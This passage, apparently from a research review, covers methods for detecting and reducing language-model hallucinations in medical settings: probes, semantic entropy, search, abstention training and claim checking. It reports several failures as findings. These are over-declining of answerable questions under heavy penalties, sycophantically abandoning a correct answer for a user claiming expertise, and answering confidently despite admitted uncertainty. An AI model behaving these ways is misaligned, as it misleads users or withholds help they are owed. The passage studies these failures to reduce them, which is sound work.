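In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained H-neuron classifiers on six types of task and tested each on the other five. The average AUROC was 0.78 on the task a classifier was trained on and 0.56 on the others, only slightly better than guessing. But the tasks included judging the tone of financial news, making moral judgements and finding security flaws in code. Mistakes on these have little in common with invented facts, so the drop between trivia and medicine would probably be smaller.

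Probes can also learn shortcuts. If a model's wrong answers to trivia questions tend to be longer, a probe may learn to measure length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) removed this shortcut by adding the word "True" or "False" to the end of each answer and training the probe to detect whether the word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so length alone could not predict whether the word was right. Probes trained this way on trivia had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on one new set of questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on another about more obscure subjects. They beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons, but the three models tested had only two or three billion parameters.

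*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Probes trained on one kind of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other kinds. But they almost completely failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics. Adding such cases to the training data fixed this, so the model's activity did contain the information needed to detect them. A medical detector would need the same kind of training, since models often repeat a clinician's mistaken suggestion.

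There is less agreement on what form the signal takes. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) argues that simple probes are enough, whereas Bhandari and colleagues found that more complex ones raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10 on familiar questions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that changing the instructions changed the pattern a probe learned, but in *HACK* (2025) probes lost less than 5 per cent of their performance when the prompts changed. The type of question seems to matter more than its wording. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues found that many detectors based on the geometry of internal activity were sensitive to a change of subject, such as from mathematics to history.

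### Flagging errors in long medical answers

A trivia answer contains one fact, but a chatbot's reply to a patient may contain dozens. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and references as a model writes them. To create the training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and reference in thousands of long answers and label it as supported or not.

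On medical prompts that the probes had not seen in training, a simple probe for Llama 3.3 had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also slightly adjusted the model had an AUROC of 0.91. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the genuine details, this version caught 71 per cent of the invented ones. If 50 of every 1,000 details were invented, it would catch about 36 of them, miss 14 and raise 95 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

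Claude also made labelling mistakes. In a check with planted errors, it missed about a fifth of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged details. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for practical use. When they used one to stop Llama 3.3 from giving doubtful answers to short factual questions, they could not reduce errors meaningfully without also losing about half of the correct answers.

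Probes trained on one model worked almost as well on text written by another, usually within 0.04 of the AUROC for the model's own text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses this by having a second model read the answer and probing that model instead of the one that wrote it. The AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.94 on a new set of question-answering tasks, but the method did less well on dialogue and summaries, and nobody has shown that it works in medicine. Much of what these probes detect may therefore be detectable from the text by any capable model, and not only from the activity of the model that wrote it. Probing a second model is useful because outsiders cannot access the internal activity of most commercial chatbots.

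### Semantic entropy

A second approach needs no access to the model's internal activity. If a model is guessing, its guess will probably change when the user asks again. The difficulty is that correct answers also change in wording. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by measuring how much the meaning varies. Their method has five steps:

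1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. The main experiments used ten answers.
2. Compare the answers. If each of two answers implies the other in the context of the question, put them in the same group. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the share p of the answers in each group. (The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. The simpler version, used here, just counts.)
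4. Calculate the entropy over the groups, H = −Σ p ln p.
5. Treat the answer as suspect if H is above a chosen threshold.

Take a question about the daily dose of a drug. Six answers give 5 mg, three give 10 mg and one gives 50 mg.

| Dose | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 10 mg | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 50 mg | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. If all ten answers gave 5 mg, they would form one group with p = 1, and the entropy would be 0 because ln 1 = 0. Ten different doses would give ln 10, or 2.30. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded sentences that all gave 5 mg could also score 2.30, and a consistent answer would look like a guess. The entropy measures how much the answers disagree, not the probability of error, and it doesn't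 show which dose is right.

The method sometimes groups answers incorrectly. When asked when a television service was launched, a model gave the year in one answer and the full date in others. The method put these in separate groups and so treated a correct answer as doubtful. It can also group different answers together. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which it counted "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames.

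The original results, from 2024, are now mainly of historical interest because the models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one biomedical set, the method's average AUROC was 0.79. Entropy without grouping, a probe, and asking the model whether its own answer was true each scored between 0.69 and 0.70. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 150 claims from biographies it had written of 21 little-known people. They turned each claim into questions, asked GPT-4 those questions and measured the entropy of its replies. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

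*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends the method as a safety gate for clinical work. But in a later test on the medical prompts used by Obeso and colleagues, a version adapted to long answers had an AUROC of only 0.60 for Llama 3.3 and 0.65 for a smaller Llama model, compared with 0.81 and 0.91 on short trivia questions. The comparison with probes is a little unfair, because the probes learned from labels made in the same way as the test's, but a detector that scores 0.60 would still be a poor safety gate.

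Another obstacle is that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes a variant from Oxford that needs less computation, the semantic entropy probe. It estimates the entropy from the model's internal activity during one answer, so the model does not have to generate more. According to Obeso and colleagues, the probe is somewhat less accurate than the full method. *SelfCheck-Eval* still samples several answers but does not compare their meanings. It counts how often the words of an answer, or close synonyms, occur across the samples, and treats rare words as suspicious.

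### The same wrong answer every time

Semantic entropy would miss a false dose if the model gave it every time, because identical answers have zero entropy whether they are right or wrong. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method, Farquhar warned that it won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and both sets of questions.

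| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the repeated errors, because Tan and colleagues selected only errors that did not vary. It often did worse than guessing because some correct answers varied a little, so it rated them as more likely to be wrong than the errors. The drop in the other detectors' performance is more informative, because nothing in their design prevents them from catching a repeated error.

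This problem may be more prominent in larger models. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied from one answer to the next became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A growing share of the remaining errors would then escape any check that compares a model's answers with one another, including the two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested.

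A second model helps detect false answers because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. The most useful second model in these tests was a larger one from another developer. It would presumably help less with a falsehood so widespread that both models had learned it.

### How far to trust a model's stated confidence

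The easiest check is to ask the model how sure it is. AUROC measures how well the model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It does not measure calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A model that claims to be 95 per cent sure of every right answer and 90 per cent sure of every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, because its confidence separates the two perfectly. But if half of its answers are wrong, it is very badly calibrated, and a user who took the 90 per cent literally would be misled.

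Asking a model whether its answer is true separates right answers from wrong ones moderately well. In 2024 tests by Farquhar and colleagues, the probability a model gave to its own answer being true had an AUROC of 0.70, and the results seemed to improve with model size. A plain yes-or-no question can do worse. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a particular player, film, city or song, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Its internal features distinguished known from unknown items much better than its replies did.

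OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 suggest that post-training worsens calibration. Newer models are also overconfident when they decide whether to answer. In the February 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues, all four models scored below zero when each wrong answer lost them nine points, so fewer than 90 per cent of the answers they gave were right.

Post-training can also weaken the internal signs of a false answer. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and tested it on answers that Llama had changed to agree with a user. The probe's AUROC was 0.74 in the pretrained model and 0.62 in the chat version. But post-training also teaches a model to decline to answer, as Claude did when asked about Michael Batkin. A developer can therefore produce a model that declines more often but whose internal signs are less reliable for detecting errors in the answers it does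 give.

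## What reduces hallucinations?

The clearest evidence is for web search and for training models to abstain. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that web search cut the hallucination rate of the best model tested from 60 to 30 per cent. Training a model to abstain can cut errors further, but the model then also declines questions it could have answered. The evidence for longer reasoning, second checks and better instructions is more mixed.

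### Web search and retrieval

A system with web search writes a query, picks documents from the results, reads some of their text and then writes an answer, often with citations. It can fail at any of these steps.

The system may find the wrong document, and reading an irrelevant article carefully doesn't help it answer. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI gave six popular models search tools and asked them about the news. Finding the relevant reports was the weakest step.

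A model may also find the right document but fail to read it. The models that Fan and colleagues tested could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. Such a model may have the title and general subject but has to fill in the details without the text.

Finally, the system may read the document but write something the text does not support. GPT-4 did this when it recommended a defibrillator setting and cited a page about a different type of defibrillator.

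These failures are rare on questions with well-documented answers. With search, GPT-5 Thinking answered 95.1 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly, which is close to the maximum because about 3 per cent of the test's answers are probably wrong. OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 0.6 to 5.7 per cent for five of its 2025 models with browsing on three tests of longer factual answers.

### A harder test

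The questions in HalluHard are about topics that fewer web pages cover. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The medical questions come from guidelines published before 2023, including those of NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Every message to the tested model includes an instruction to cite sources for its factual claims.

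For law, research and medicine, a program takes up to five claims from each answer and looks up the source cited for each one. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist, if its details are wrong, or if it doesn't support the claim. One model, for example, cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but said the test covered "time-sensitive knowledge", when it includes only questions whose answers do not change over time. A true statement also counts as a hallucination if its source is real but doesn't support it, so a rate of 30 per cent does not mean that 30 per cent of the statements were untrue. For programming, the whole answer counts as a hallucination if it contains one invented package or function.

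The table shows the rates without and with search for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both ways.

| Questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

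Search helped most with research and medicine, where the models did worst without it. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 on law or to Claude on programming, where the small increases could easily be due to chance.

On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a missing or incorrect source from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent for Claude and from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent for GPT-5.2. Most of the remaining errors were claims that the cited source did not support, which made up 29.5 per cent of Claude's claims and 51.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's.

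Claude's lead may be partly due to its choice of sources. It cited encyclopaedias much more often, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many in PDFs it couldn't open. A researcher might still prefer GPT-5.2's sources, but someone would need to read the papers.

The rates without search are probably higher than in ordinary use, because every message included an instruction to give citations. In Naboulsi's experiment, a similar request roughly doubled the share of answers with a fabricated citation. The program that judged the claims is also imperfect. Its decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched those of two human checkers 87.9 per cent of the time, in a sample of just ten answers, all on research. The results date from February 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models. Current models would probably have lower rates, because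 newer or larger models within each family generally did better. For example, GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8 per cent without reasoning or search, compared with 71.8 per cent for GPT-5.

### Search limited to medical sources

A medical system can avoid unreliable websites by searching only guidelines, textbooks and journals. The four clinical tools in the NOHARM benchmark had the lowest rates of severe error, and OpenEvidence invented no references in a small test in 2024. CORA, the system for skin disease, was still wrong in one in eight decisions.

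These results don't show how much the restriction itself helps, because the tools differ from ordinary chatbots in other ways. To measure its effect, researchers would have to run the same model on the same questions, once with the open web and once with medical sources only. HalluHard suggests that restricting a model to reliable sources can't stop it from citing a guideline correctly but misstating what it recommends.

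### Training a model to decline

Tests that mark answers only as right or wrong give a model no reason to decline, and right-or-wrong rewards have the same effect in training. *TruthRL* (2025) explains this with two answers to the same question, one that declines and one that is false. The training method compares several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer that isn't right earns −1, both score the same and training favors neither. If declining earns 0 instead, it scores half a point above the pair's average, and the false answer scores half a point below. In the experiments, the right-or-wrong reward soon drove abstention almost to zero, whereas the reward with a separate value for declining preserved it.

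In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models with the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, which has an adjustable penalty for wrong answers. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, on 25,600 multiple-choice medical questions, using a different penalty for each copy. The table shows the results per 100 new questions, and its last column compares each row with the one above.

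| Penalty for an error | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 0.0 | – |
| 1 | 31.9 | 21.9 | 46.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 15.9 | 5.2 | 78.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 92.8 | 2.3 |

When the model begins to decline questions, its errors fall steeply and it loses relatively few right answers. Errors fall more slowly as the number of questions it answers approaches zero. By the last row, the model loses more than two right answers for each further error it avoids, and it answers only seven questions in 100. A copy trained with a penalty of 10 declined almost everything.

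The pattern was similar on longer case descriptions from another medical exam, which the copies had not seen in training. With a penalty of 5, errors fell from 47.5 to 0.8 per cent, and correct answers fell from 52.5 to 4.8 per cent.

The penalty removes far fewer right answers when the model can answer more of the questions correctly to begin with. Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment on difficult mathematics problems with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 6.3 per cent and right answers only from 88.5 to 87.6 per cent, so the model lost about one right answer for every six errors it avoided. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.8 per cent, but it also cut right answers to 62.9 per cent.

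The models also differed in how well they chose which questions to decline. In mathematics, the copy with a penalty of 1 declined problems that the unpenalised copy had answered correctly only 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.5 per cent overall. In medicine, the figures were 37.6 and 50.1 per cent. The small medical model was therefore declining many questions it could have answered correctly, and its reward did not help it tell these from the questions it would have got wrong.

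*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for declining to answer reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, again particularly in larger models.

Partial knowledge of a subject can make it harder for a model to decline a question. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A model with no ability in Māori can decline, but one with some ability has to assess whether it is enough to answer. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern with 350 short questions. Models often declined when asked about invented artworks and papers, but tended to guess about obscure real ones. The medical tests in which models accepted invented diseases were different, because the disease was a passing detail in a case and nobody asked whether it existed.

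Systems that search also need training in when to decline, since a search may find nothing useful. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for declining each question at 1 − p*, where p* is an adjusted estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly. If p* is 0.2, declining earns 0.8 and answering earns 0.2 on average, so the model learns to decline. If p* is 0.7, declining earns only 0.3, so the model learns to answer. The method also subtracts a penalty when the model behaves badly across a batch of questions. This is meant to prevent the constant refusal that Mohamadi and colleagues saw at high penalties.

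Ideally, one model would adjust its caution to whatever penalty the user stated. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model for mathematics by varying the penalty and including it in the prompt. The share of questions it declined to answer changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained copies. For now, a hospital that wants a very cautious model may need one trained for that purpose.

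Training can also target false claims without rewarding refusals. Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a refuted-claim rate of 2.45 per cent for the medical model Baichuan-M3 with "fact-aware" reinforcement learning and 4.68 per cent without it. The page gives no measure of completeness, so some of the reduction might have come from the model saying less.

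### Longer reasoning

Many newer models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This lets a model notice a contradiction or work out something it would otherwise have guessed, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it counted the letters in its own name. But reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

The evidence on whether reasoning reduces factual errors is mixed. On HalluHard's legal questions, without search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4 per cent of claims with reasoning off and 28.8 per cent with a little reasoning. The rate rose to 33.5 per cent at the medium setting and fell to 25.7 per cent at the high one. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7 and 46.2 per cent at all three of its settings. On medical guidelines, reasoning did not improve GPT-5.2's rate, which was 72.7 per cent without it and 74.0 per cent with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model averaged 76.8 per cent over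 all four subjects, compared with 75.8 per cent for the ordinary version.

The results are uneven partly because models write more when they reason more. GPT-5.2's legal answers cited 647 different references with reasoning off and 920 at the high setting, and each additional reference could be wrong. The subject may also matter, because a legal exam question often includes the facts and requires the model to apply a rule, which involves more reasoning than a question about what a guideline recommends.

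Reasoning does not reliably make models decline to answer more often. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which reasoning made models decline less often. When Fan's team tested models on short questions, GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning than without, but DeepSeek tended to decline less often.

A model may write that it is uncertain and then answer anyway. In one of the logic puzzles that Mohamadi and colleagues used, a model trained without a penalty for wrong answers wrote "I think I'm stuck here" and then gave a wrong solution. It was wrong on 48.4 per cent of its attempts at that puzzle. A copy trained with a penalty of 1 was wrong on 7.8 per cent and declined to answer on 70.3 per cent. Both copies' reasoning showed that the puzzle was difficult for them, but only the second copy's training gave it an incentive to decline.

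### Checking the answer afterwards

A verification pass splits a finished answer into claims and compares each claim with a source. The same model or a different one can do this. For example, the program that scores HalluHard searches for evidence in up to five rounds, opens web pages and PDFs, selects the most relevant passages and then checks whether the source exists and supports the claim.

Reading the full text seems to help a program check claims. SAFE, an older program that uses only the short extracts returned by a search engine, matched the human checkers on 81.8 per cent of decisions about whether claims were supported, compared with 87.9 per cent for the HalluHard program. The two human checkers agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent. Checking ten answers took them about ten hours, whereas the HalluHard program's searches for the same number cost about 11 cents, plus the cost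 of running GPT-5-mini.

Suppose 30 claims in 100 are unsupported, and a checker correctly judges 88 per cent of both the supported and the unsupported claims. It would catch about 26 of the 30 unsupported claims and wrongly reject about eight of the other 70. Deleting every rejected claim would leave roughly 65, about four of them unsupported. That would be a large improvement, though the reader would lose about eight supported claims.

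Checking whether a reference exists is a narrower task, but models still make mistakes at it. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested 12 language models and one citation database on 2,526 references, some genuine and some faulty. The faults ranged from a made-up DOI, which is easy to detect, to a title only slightly different from a real one. Smaller models raised many false alarms, and better prompts did not fully solve this. The ranking of the checkers also depended on whether a real paper with the wrong venue counted as a hallucination. A journal would need to decide whether to count such errors before choosing a tool to screen submissions.

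When one model checks another's answers, both can make the same mistake. If a false claim is common on the web, both have probably learned it, and a checker that relies on its own knowledge will approve it. Using a checker from another developer helps, since different models tend to repeat different errors, but some errors are still shared. In tests by Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to some questions, and Llama 3.1-70B gave that same answer on 9.6 per cent of them. Comparing several answers from one model, as semantic entropy does, gives even less protection against such errors.

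The model that writes an answer and the checker can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. If neither can open a PDF, both will depend on the same abstract or extract. The checker should therefore have access to the full source and preferably look for evidence independently.

Checking an answer claim by claim can't reveal what it leaves out, such as a warning. To find omissions, a checker has to start from the source or from a list of what the answer should contain, as the doctors who evaluated the Tortus notes did. Human review can also fail, as it did when doctors followed CORA's wrong answers.

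### Instructions and temperature

Telling a model that wrong answers will be penalised has little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and advanced science, allowed them to decline, and stated a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined less than 1 per cent of the time and got more than 10 per cent of the answers wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that answers every question and gets 10 per cent wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always declines gets zero.

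Even a model that had not yet gone through penalty training did not decline to answer more often when the researchers raised the stated penalty from 1 to 5. The share of cases in which it declined fell slightly, from 6.6 to 5.9 per cent. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA did adjust to a stated penalty, but too little.

More specific instructions can work much better. When warned to use only validated medical information, GPT-5 stopped accepting most of the invented details, probably because the warning specified what to look for, whereas a penalty only indicates that mistakes matter. But a general request to avoid inaccuracies made most models overstate findings more often in their summaries, so an instruction needs testing on its intended task.

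*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) goes further and describes invented references as "entirely prompt-sensitive". That is hard to reconcile with the test of 26 models on biomedical references, where fabrication rates for the same prompts ranged from about 10 to 98 per cent across models. The paper still gives sound advice, which is to design the prompt carefully and then look up every reference in databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

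In HalluHard's legal, research and medical conversations, the hallucination rate rose with each answer, apparently because the models were building on their own mistakes. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming conversations the rate fell, as broad requests narrowed to a single function or bug. Asking narrow questions and starting a new conversation after spotting an error may therefore help, although HalluHard did not test either remedy.

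Lowering the temperature doesn't help when the most probable answer is false, because the model will give that answer more often. Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates were largely stable across temperature settings, as in the test with invented medical details. A low temperature did help in the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied. There, the model's input contained the correct wording, which may be why more predictable choices helped.

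### Matching remedies to errors

| Error | Remedies with evidence behind them | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Web search; training to decline; reasoning in some models; checking claims against sources | Obscure facts that search does not find; refusals of questions the model could have answered |
| Invented reference | Web search; looking up every reference in databases | Wrong details in real references; false alarms |
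| Unsupported citation | Search that reads the full source; checking each claim against the cited text | With search, 29.5 to 51.6 per cent of claims on HalluHard's research questions |
| Accepted false premise | A specific warning in the prompt; further training to object | Possible doubt about real but rare conditions, which the tests did not measure |
| Omission | Asking for a complete answer; comparing the answer with the source or a list of required points | Most severe errors in NOHARM; training to decline does not help |
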